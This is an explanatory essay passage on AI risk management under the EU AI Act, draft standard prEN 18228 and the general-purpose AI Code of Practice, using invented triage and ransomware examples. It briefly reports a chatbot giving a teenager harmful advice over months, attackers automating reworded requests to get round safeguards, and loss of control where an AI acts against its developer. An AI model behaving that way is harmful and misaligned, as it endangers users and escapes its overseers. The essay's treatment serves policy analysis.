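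A study of outcomes would be feasible. Suppose researchers compare hospitals whose triage vendors have a 42001 certificate with hospitals whose vendors do not, and count dangerous errors for a year. If the averages are really λ₁ and λ₂ errors per hospital, and errors strike independently, the number of hospitals needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is about

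n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)².

The study would need about 10 hospitals in each group if certification halved the errors from 5 to 2.5, but about 71 if it reduced them only from 5 to 4. Every hospital would have to review its records in the same way, because a hospital that looks harder finds more errors. Vendors who seek a certificate may also have been more careful already, so the researchers would have to account for that, perhaps by measuring the same vendors' errors before and after certification.

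## The EU AI Act returns to harm, 2021–2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and leaves most others alone. High-risk systems fall in between, and a company may sell them in the EU only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and risk management. General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The vendor of the triage model is a "provider" under the Act because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the hospital is a "deployer" because it uses the system.

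The Commission's 2021 proposal did not define risk. Schuett analysed it using the definition in Guide 51, because the proposed process seemed to be inspired by that guide. Article 3 of the final Act defines risk almost exactly as Guide 51 does, by the probability and severity of harm.

*Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of European Commission webinar slides, contrasts this definition with "the effect of uncertainty" and explains that it matches the EU's other product laws, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices. In each, legislators decide what to protect and set essential requirements, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail.

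Under this definition, the triage vendor cannot treat a risk to patients by buying insurance. But the Act does not define "harm". The officials gave its usual meaning in product law, injury or damage, which works well for health. The Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, which a company can violate without injuring anyone.

### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life.

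| Step | What the provider must do | For the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and analyse | Find the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Young women with heart attacks may land too low on the list |
| Estimate and evaluate | Consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | A hospital may use the adult model for children |
| Learn from use | Evaluate further risks that appear in monitoring data | Several hospitals report more errors in winter |
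| Adopt measures | Choose appropriate measures aimed at these risks | Retrain the model on more varied records |

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible", then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Because the triage model ranks young women badly, its vendor would first have to try retraining it, then perhaps add a fixed rule for dangerous blood pressure, and use the manual only to warn about whatever problem remained.

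The provider must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the system against them before selling it. It must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

Under Article 9, the provider's measures must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Schuett reads risk management as a process that the provider repeats until it meets this requirement. Article 9 does not state outright that development and deployment must stop if the provider never meets it, but Schuett considers this a logical consequence.

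The judgement also affects other parts of the Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that the risk management system helps a provider determine what counts as "effective" human oversight or "appropriate" data. A vendor that accepts a high risk of under-ranking can therefore justify less varied training records.

### What "judged acceptable" leaves open

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, but another article assigns that duty to the provider. It also does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Schuett suggested using Guide 51's description of tolerable risk, the level accepted on the current values of society, interpreted in light of the Act's aim of a high level of protection. He added that providers might also want to consider their own risk appetite. This fits badly with the rest of his suggestion, because risk appetite is the amount of risk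 an organisation wants to take, while the people at risk here are patients. Schuett acknowledged that setting these thresholds was an open problem, and expected providers to use their own definitions or popular ones until standards gave more guidance.

The Act also leaves unclear how hard a provider has to look for risks. Schuett proposed counting a risk as "known" if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. For risks that have not yet caused harm, he suggested that the effort should grow with the possible impact. A triage vendor that had never checked the rankings of women and men separately could then hardly argue that a fatal error was unforeseeable.

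Read literally, the duty to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible" applies whatever the cost. Suppose the vendor could buy records from ten more hospitals for £20 million, and that this would prevent one death every 50 years. At £2.5 million per death prevented, the benefit is £50,000 a year, or £500,000 over ten years, which is a fortieth of the cost. On that reading, the vendor would have to buy the records, though the British test of gross disproportion would excuse it from doing so.

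The Commission has taken the strict view before. According to research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it required a change to the ISO standard for medical devices so that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The researchers' survey of industry responses indicated that companies were unsure how far they had to go. The rule seemed to encourage them to hide their cost-benefit analyses rather than stop doing them.

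The final Act is less strict, because Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The French presidency of the Council had proposed this limit in 2022. The limit is sensible for problems a vendor cannot fix, such as a hospital's shortage of nurses, but it could also exempt the risks that matter most. If a model ranks patients with a certain rare disease incorrectly and no available records would correct this, the vendor might argue that Article 9 does not apply to that risk. Under Schuett's reading of the original proposal, the vendor would have had to stop. A regulator could answer that the vendor can reasonably eliminate the risk through design, by excluding these patients from the model's intended use.

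### Why the ISO standards were not enough

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, including risk management and quality management. That month, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) reviewed the two bodies' plans in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They found gaps, but dedicated European standards were already due to fill many of them.

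A year later, the webinar slides listed the shortcomings of ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 for this purpose. Their objectives and terminology differ from the Act's, starting with the definition of risk. They deal mainly with organisations and little with products, contain few requirements, and do not cover everything in the Act. In October 2024, the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* described the main problem, the "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing the risks that AI systems may pose to individuals.

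ISO/IEC 23894 would have failed even with the right definition, because it contains only guidance, and the Joint Research Centre notes that such a document cannot give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* rejects it because its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A company applying 42001 can choose Guide 51's definition, but a law that protects patients cannot leave this choice to the vendor.

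JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness together with ISO and IEC. It cited the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Schuett had expected the European standards to resemble the international ones, since standards bodies usually aim for compatibility.

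### A draft built on product safety

JTC 21 finished its draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the committee was revising the draft's scope. The draft went to enquiry in May 2026. According to the excerpt in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A Slovenian summary on the same page, apparently written for the older scope, still includes effects on organisations and the market.

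The draft is meant for providers and follows "product-safety-focused risk management". Its closest model is ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, and nearly every heading in the draft has a counterpart there. Both begin with management's responsibilities, a plan and a file for the records. They then cover risk analysis, evaluation and control, a judgement of the overall residual risk, and monitoring after sale.

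ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer of a medical device weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit if the device doesn't meet its risk criteria and further measures are impracticable. The draft has no separate clause for this, so the vendor of a triage model that causes one death a year, where nurses alone would cause 1.25, would presumably have to include that comparison in its criteria from the start.

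The draft includes a hierarchy of risk control, in keeping with Article 9. This hierarchy is much older than the Act. In Guide 51, it starts with inherently safe design, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. It does not include ISO 31000's options of sharing a risk or taking more of it.

The provider must set separate criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk. Suppose the vendor identifies 40 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death per visit, and its limit for a single hazard is 1 in 100,000. Each hazard passes easily. Together they come to

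40 × 1/500,000 = 1/12,500 per visit,

or four deaths a year at the hospital. If the overall limit were 1 in 50,000, the model would fail. This closes the gap that Koopman and Widen found in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks. Under the draft, the overall residual risk has to be acceptable for foreseeable misuse as well as for the intended purpose.

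JTC 21 uses "safety" in this document to mean protection from harm, although it notes that product safety standards understand the word as "the absence of unacceptable risk". The likely reason is the Act's phrase "risks to health, safety and fundamental rights". Under the product safety definition, a "risk to safety" would be a risk to the absence of unacceptable risk, which is circular. Defining safety as protection from harm avoids this problem but sets no threshold for acceptable harm, and one is needed because no triage system, for example, protects every patient. In practice, JTC 21 supplies the threshold through the term "acceptable risk", which it takes from Guide 51 together with its synonym "tolerable risk".

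ISO 31000 appears only in a one-page informative annex.

### The provider sets the level

Providers must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft lets them choose the acceptable levels. Vendor B in the earlier comparison judged its risk only by its chance of bankruptcy. Here it would have to use a criterion for harm to patients instead. It could still propose a lenient limit, such as a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, if it found evidence to support it.

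The Act restricts this freedom by requiring the vendor to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which JTC 21 describes as what people currently accept as good practice in technology. If competing models made half as many dangerous errors, a lenient limit would be hard to defend. Article 9 also requires the vendor to reduce risks through design, whatever limit it chooses.

JTC 21 considers it useful to consult the people affected, or proxies such as patients' organisations, when setting the criteria. But it defines consultation as "seeking views before making a decision", so the vendor still decides. The vendor's management therefore has to work out for itself what society's current values are.

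Leaving out numerical limits makes sense because the standard has to cover both a triage model and a program that sorts job applications. The Joint Research Centre doubted that general standards could prescribe even accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. The argument is weaker for deaths, because HSE set a single upper limit on the public's risk of death, 1 in 10,000 a year, for British industry generally. JTC 21 could have set a similar limit for physical injury and left other harms to judgement.

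### Harm without injury

JTC 21 changed Guide 51's definition of harm by removing damage to property and the environment and adding interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment now counts only when it can lead to injury or to such interference.

Interference means an "impairment of the protection provided" and does not require any loss. If an employee of the triage vendor reads a patient's record without permission, the patient has suffered harm, even if the intrusion has no further consequences and the patient never finds out. Under Guide 51, this would not be harm. People's own perceptions may count as evidence of interference, but they do not determine whether it occurred.

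Removing property creates an inconsistency. The draft repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes "serious harm to property or the environment". If an AI system burned down an empty warehouse without endangering anyone, the provider would have to report a kind of serious incident that the draft's risk process did not require it to consider.

### Five errors, unevenly spread

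Suppose half of the triage model's five dangerous errors a year fall on a tenth of the patients. That is 2.5 errors in 5,000 visits, or 1 in 2,000. The rate for everyone else is 1 in 18,000, and the average is still 1 in 10,000. The vendor could retrain the model to halve the errors in the smaller group, but that would cause more errors among other patients. The hospital could also switch the model off and rely on nurses, who under-rank 1 in 8,000 patients in either group. As before, one in five under-ranked patients dies.

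| | Errors a year in the smaller group | Errors a year among everyone else | Error rate, smaller group | Error rate, everyone else | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 |
| Retrained model | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 |
| Nurses alone | 0.625 | 5.625 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.25 |

If the vendor multiplies probability by severity for all patients together, the result for both the current and retrained models is one death in 50,000 visits. The calculation gives no reason to prefer the retrained model, although most people would probably see one.

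The vendor can do better by calculating the risk for each group separately. With the current model, the risk of death per visit is 1 in 10,000 for the smaller group and 1 in 90,000 for everyone else. A limit of 1 in 15,000 for every group would rule out the current model and allow the retrained one, which has a risk of 1 in 20,000 for the smaller group. Such a limit protects people from excessive risk, but it does not address inequality between groups. If the limit were 1 in 5,000, the current model would pass even though the smaller group faces nine times the risk of everyone else.

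The draft allows a third approach, because unequal treatment can itself interfere with a fundamental right. Interference does not require injury, so it arguably affects everyone in the smaller group, including the 4,997 or so whom the model ranks correctly. Its probability is then close to 1, and the risk depends on its severity. JTC 21 notes that its definition "does not imply numerical measure of severity". Multiplying probability by severity does not help here, and the vendor has to judge how serious the inequality is and whether anything justifies it.

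Somebody first has to notice the difference. In a single year the hospital would see two or three errors in each group, which could easily be chance. Ten years of records would show 25 errors in 50,000 visits by the smaller group and 25 in 450,000 visits by the others. The smaller group's error rate would then be 9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 16. That is ample evidence of a difference, if somebody thinks to compare these groups.

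### Absolute and qualified rights

JTC 21 defines an absolute right as one that nobody may limit or infringe under any circumstances, even in a declared emergency. The usual example is the right not to be tortured. A qualified right, such as privacy, permits interference under conditions set by law. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limitation must have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

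No benefit can compensate for interference with an absolute right, so a provider may not accept it in exchange for shorter waits or fewer deaths. But risk management deals with events that have not yet happened, and the definitions do not specify how small the probability of interference must be. Few systems could pass if it had to be zero, and if a very small probability is acceptable, the provider again has to choose a limit, though a much stricter one.

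Equal treatment works more like a qualified right when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. EU law calls this indirect discrimination and allows it if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The triage model would probably be a case of indirect discrimination if nobody had instructed it to treat women differently.

This test can distinguish the two models. Minimising deaths is a legitimate aim, but the current model's inequality is not necessary for it, since the retrained model causes the same number of deaths with a smaller gap. The vendor should therefore retrain. Switching the model off would remove the gap entirely, but compared with using the retrained model, it would save one life in the smaller group and lead to three more deaths among the other patients every eight years. There is no formula for judging proportionality here, but losing three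 lives to save one is a strong argument that the remaining inequality is justified.

The answer also depends on who the patients are. The Charter protects young women by sex and age, but patients who share only an unusual blood chemistry may have no protected characteristic, in which case the argument from discrimination fails even though their risk is the same. The vendor therefore still needs a limit on the risk to every group. JTC 21's definition of a vulnerable group is somewhat broader than the Charter's list, because it includes people at greater risk through their social or economic circumstances, even temporarily.

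JTC 21 also distinguishes rights that bind only states from "privately enforceable" rights, which companies have an enhanced legal responsibility to protect. A public hospital could therefore be responsible for a right that does not directly bind the vendor. The Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy most high-risk systems. Mantelero (2024), a law professor in Turin, examined which methods would suit that assessment.

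Rights are also difficult to test. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft companion standard, lists ways to verify that measures against such risks work, including consulting the people affected and the public bodies that enforce these rights, testing under real-world conditions, and review by independent experts. For the triage model, a patients' organisation might notice that older migrants describe chest pain in words the model was never trained on, a problem that error rates would not show until someone had died.

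### Critics and defenders

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to standards bodies. EU product law is supposed to leave those decisions to the EU's institutions and only technical ones to standards bodies. The draft supports the institute's argument. The legislators required residual risk to be acceptable without setting the level, and JTC 21 in turn left the level to providers. A national authority can challenge a provider's choice, but if the provider has followed a cited standard, the authority has to prove that the system does not conform.

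*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* discusses the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to show compliance with EU rules. Under other product safety laws the mark concerns safety, but the AI Act is also meant to prevent adverse effects on fundamental rights. A hospital that sees the mark on a triage model might assume that an independent assessor has checked the model for discrimination, when the vendor may have set the criterion itself.

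In *The AI Act*, Mantelero (2025) called the law's risk management a "realpolitik compromise" between protecting rights and the expected benefits of AI. He regretted that legislators had moved away from a broader approach centred on whether society finds an AI system acceptable. Under that approach, people could ask whether they want a machine to rank patients at all before anyone estimates its errors.

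The German electrotechnical association VDE describes the standard more favourably, as a clearly structured process that translates the Act's requirements and extends the approach of ISO 14971 beyond physical safety. This helps medical device makers, who can add rights to a process their staff already know. The Commission expects harmonised standards to give providers legal certainty and reduce the risk of legal challenges.

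Both sides have a point. The process will probably make vendors look for discrimination and privacy problems they would otherwise have missed, and record what they find. It is a much less convincing way to decide how much of either problem is acceptable. A legal limit on deaths, or a requirement that each provider publish its criteria, would answer part of the criticism without changing the process.

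Critics have also objected to how the standards are developed, and one complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the Commission's role. In January 2025 the Commission met the complainant's representatives to discuss transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of experts in JTC 21. In May the complainant sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standardisation must follow the principles of the rule of law. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers but do not draft the standards. The Commission had asked for measures to involve small companies and civil society, but access to the texts remains a problem. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells the draft of prEN 18228 from €173.40, so patients have to pay to see how a company may judge the risk to them.

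### Where the rules stand

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard finished for the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. In the 2025 draft, quality meant fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes customers' expectations. The Commission cited the finished standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A vendor that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but the Commission has not yet cited a standard for risk management under Article 9.

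The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026) records that a 12-week ballot on prEN 18228 opened on 7 May. DIN's public enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November. No result seems to have appeared by early December, so the provisions on acceptability and rights may still change. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. In October 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* noted that the deadline for the harmonised standards had passed before the full set was available.

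The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. The EU amended the Act shortly before the first date with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The Commission had proposed postponing the requirements until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as triage, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, if prEN 18228 appears as planned and the Commission cites it as quickly as it cited EN 18286, the triage vendor will have between five and six months to apply it.

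## Tolerable risk and general-purpose models, 2023–2026

Tolerable risk depends on the context in which a system is used. The vendor of the triage model knows what its product is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, does not, because people can use it in thousands of contexts. A nurse may use it to summarise records, a student to learn chemistry and a criminal to write fraudulent emails.

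Leading developers have responded by specifying which abilities, rather than what level of risk, would lead them to withhold a model or protect it more strongly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Marta Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each step of risk management for these models and classified the unsolved problems by whether researchers disagree, companies have not carried out what everybody agrees on, or AI practice conflicts with established risk management. They placed the lack of acceptance criteria tied to actual harm in the third category. Other industries have methods for setting such criteria, but AI developers mostly use a different method.

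### Why the usual methods fail

Makers of valves and cars can count failures, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. By the formula used for the hospital's visits, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, but developers replace their models within months.

The harms may also be so large that the risk estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about their probability. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people at 1 in 100,000, which gives an average of 10 deaths a year. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the average is 1,000 deaths a year, and no test of the model could show which probability is right.

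Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption of independence behind the hospital's tests, because attackers, unlike the hospital's patients, search for a model's weaknesses. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 differently worded requests for help with a crime. An attacker who automatically tries 10,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse and share it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

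Other harms build up too slowly for ordinary tests to catch. Ziosi and colleagues describe a case in which a chatbot gave a 16-year-old harmful advice over months, in many separate chats, before the teenager's suicide. A test that scores single answers would be unlikely to detect this.

A model's abilities can also grow after its developer tests it, because users connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. The developer cannot calculate these abilities from the design, because the model learned them from data, as the triage model did.

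### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold specifies a dangerous ability that a model might have and commits the developer to a response once a model has it. The developer chooses a type of harm, describes the ability that would make it much easier to cause, and devises tests for that ability, which it repeats as models improve. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies set thresholds that require them to stop development or release, while others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, set a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last.

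Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

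Neither threshold is a probability of harm. A model below the higher threshold has a tolerable risk only if several further assumptions hold.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The tests reveal everything the model can do | Attackers give it better instructions or tools than the testers did |
| Success in a test means success in the world | The model answers written questions well, but its users fail in the laboratory |
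| Below the threshold, the model adds little risk | A weaker model removes the one obstacle that was stopping an attacker |
| The required safeguards are strong enough | Somebody publishes a wording that gets round them |
| The number and skill of attackers stay the same | A new group forms that wants to use such a weapon |

The last assumption concerns the world outside the model, so no test of the model can check it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a capability score as an input to a risk estimate and objects to developers using it as the estimate itself. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers) likewise criticizes current practice, in which developers typically compare test results with capability thresholds and do not estimate the actual risk.

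*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Yu and colleagues, uses ideas from engineering and risk theory to review more than 200 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. It finds technical and conceptual shortcomings and recommends that designers use probabilistic measures, map what they cannot measure, and connect each score to something in the real world. For example, a 99% refusal rate on dangerous requests shows little about the probability of harm if the 1% that the model answers are the requests a skilled criminal would make.

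### Starting from a risk threshold

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers should first decide how much risk is too much. This risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer would then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit, and set its capability thresholds at that level.

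Other industries already have such figures, including the British nuclear limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, a figure Ziosi and colleagues quote from Koessler and colleagues.

Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if someone can work out reasonably well how a capability leads to harm.

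### From a ransomware scenario to an estimate

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, reviewed established techniques for this task and compared five industries that use them. They define risk modelling as combining a scenario, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and severe that harm is. Without the scenario, the estimate may leave out important routes to harm, and people need the estimate to weigh risks, costs and benefits.

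Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario, without figures, in which criminal groups use AI to attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The AI collects email addresses, writes convincing messages and produces the malicious code. They also describe a method that starts from what happens without AI, divides the attack into steps, and uses test results to estimate how much AI changes each step. Other researchers have applied this method to nine types of cyberattack. The following example illustrates it with invented figures.

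| Step | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Plausible range of increase | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active criminal groups | 500 | 600 | × 1.2 | 1 to 1.44 | Police records |
| Companies each group attacks in a year | 2,000 | 4,000 | × 2 | 1 to 4 | Timed trials with and without the model |
| Chance that an employee lets the attackers in | 5% | 7.5% | × 1.5 | 1 to 2.25 | Trials with simulated fraudulent emails |
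| Chance that the attackers then lock the files | 20% | 25% | × 1.25 | 1 to 1.56 | Tests on a copy of a company network |

If each successful attack costs the victim €100,000, the yearly losses are

500 × 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × €100,000 = €1 billion without AI, and

600 × 4,000 × 0.075 × 0.25 × €100,000 = €4.5 billion with AI.

The model's abilities therefore add €3.5 billion a year to losses. The uncertainty is large because each range begins at 1, where AI makes no difference. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true increase, the increases are lognormally distributed, and the four errors are independent, the 90% interval for the added loss runs from about €0.9 billion to €9.6 billion. The average added loss is about €4.1 billion, higher than the central estimate because the true figure could be further above that estimate than below it.

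The errors are probably not independent. If the model writes better than the experts thought, it may help attackers reach more companies and deceive more employees. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would widen to between zero and €19 billion. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They recommend choosing experts whose past estimates were well calibrated, reporting uncertainty explicitly, and making new estimates whenever tests or incidents provide more evidence.

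A developer can also work back from a limit on losses to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most €2 billion a year to losses, which would triple the total. The increases in the other three steps already multiply losses by 2.25, so a group may attack at most 3 ÷ 2.25 = 1.33 times as many companies with the model as without it. The developer can set its capability threshold at this gain of one third and test for it by timing people in a trial.

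This threshold relies on central estimates. If the regulator wanted to be 95% sure that the added loss stayed below €2 billion, the model would fail even if the trial proved that it did not speed attackers up, because the uncertainty in the other three steps would be enough to exceed the limit. The developer would have to add safeguards or gather better evidence, but it would at least know which steps to study.

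### Objections to numerical limits

Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare very different risks. A developer that wants to release its model could also choose inputs that bring the result just under the limit. In the ransomware example, changing the first three increases to 1.1, 1.5 and 1.3, all well within their ranges, would reduce the added loss from €3.5 billion to about €1.7 billion.

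Some harms, such as interference with rights, are hard to quantify. No relevant historical data exist for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Numerical estimates for such events would rest mainly on the opinions of experts, who might all be wrong in the same way.

These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but they are not reasons to prefer capability thresholds. A developer that sets a threshold at a gain of one third has still accepted some amount of harm below it, without saying how much. With an explicit calculation, a critic can dispute the number of criminal groups or ask why nobody considered hospitals as victims, while a bare capability threshold leaves much less to examine.

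Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against particular unacceptable events. They would like the same approach for advanced AI, but they acknowledge that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees for systems whose inner workings they do not understand. They call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, regulators would have to rely more on probabilities than they do in industries where the probabilities are easier to estimate.

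### More dangerous than what?

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between its risk and a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found several baselines in use, including human performance, the developer's previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulators use a similar principle when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

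The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the ransomware example, suppose five companies offer equally capable models. If criminals could switch freely to another company's model, withdrawing any one of the five would prevent almost no attacks. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of nearly zero while the five together add €3.5 billion a year.

A moving baseline causes another problem. If each release is allowed to raise losses by up to 10% over the previous one, eight releases can more than double them, even though each passed the test. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline, such as losses in a year before such models existed, avoids this build-up but becomes harder to estimate as the world changes in other ways.

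Developers also tend to judge each type of risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often have no criteria for total risk, or leave them unstated. ISO 26262 has a similar gap, but the gap in company frameworks is harder to close because there is no agreed way to add financial losses, deaths and a loss of public trust.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act has additional rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and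 security.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits a developer to writing a framework that explains how it will decide whether systemic risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk, the developer identifies scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate".

The developer must then set measurable risk tiers, "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. The definitions may also include estimates of risk. The developer must justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require, and forecast when its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached. According to AI Frontiers, an advantage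 of fixing the tiers in advance is that the developer can no longer wait until it is about to release a model to choose the limit.

The decision must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get round the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If outside testers usually get scores 1.3 times as high as the developer's, and new tools typically raise scores by a further factor of 1.2 after release, the developer should act at

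50% ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ 32%.

A model that scored 35% in the developer's own tests would be below the tier but inside the margin. The Code requires an appropriate margin but doesn't specify its size, so another developer could use 45% for the same tier. This calculation also leaves out the safeguards, which would need their own margin.

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer must take measures before proceeding if the risks are unacceptable or it can foresee that they soon will be. These include withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model or restricting its use, as necessary. The developer must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a company cannot comply by keeping an unacceptably dangerous model for its own staff. The duty to stop is more explicit in the Code than in Article 9, which only implies it.

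Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In the ransomware example, one such condition might be a rise in the number of criminal groups above 700. Officials can use these conditions to tell when the developer should reconsider. But the Code sets no level of harm for them to compare with the developer's choice. Like the triage vendor, the developer chooses its own limit, though for much larger harms.

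### Official interpretation in 2026

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. The taskforce's third meeting covered how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed clauses in some company frameworks that let a developer advance its models' capabilities if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office would accept these "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that pointing to a competitor is not enough on its own, but that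 the AI Office has not settled how to determine whether the competitor's model is actually less safe. The position limits the race to lower standards that such clauses could start, but does not prevent developers from using competitors as a baseline in their ordinary risk estimates.

The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains that a developer must allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Separating these tasks makes it harder for the manager who wants to release a model to be the only person who judges its risk. The developer can still assign all four to its own staff.

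The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of this guidance or enforcement appears to have produced a numerical limit on systemic risk.

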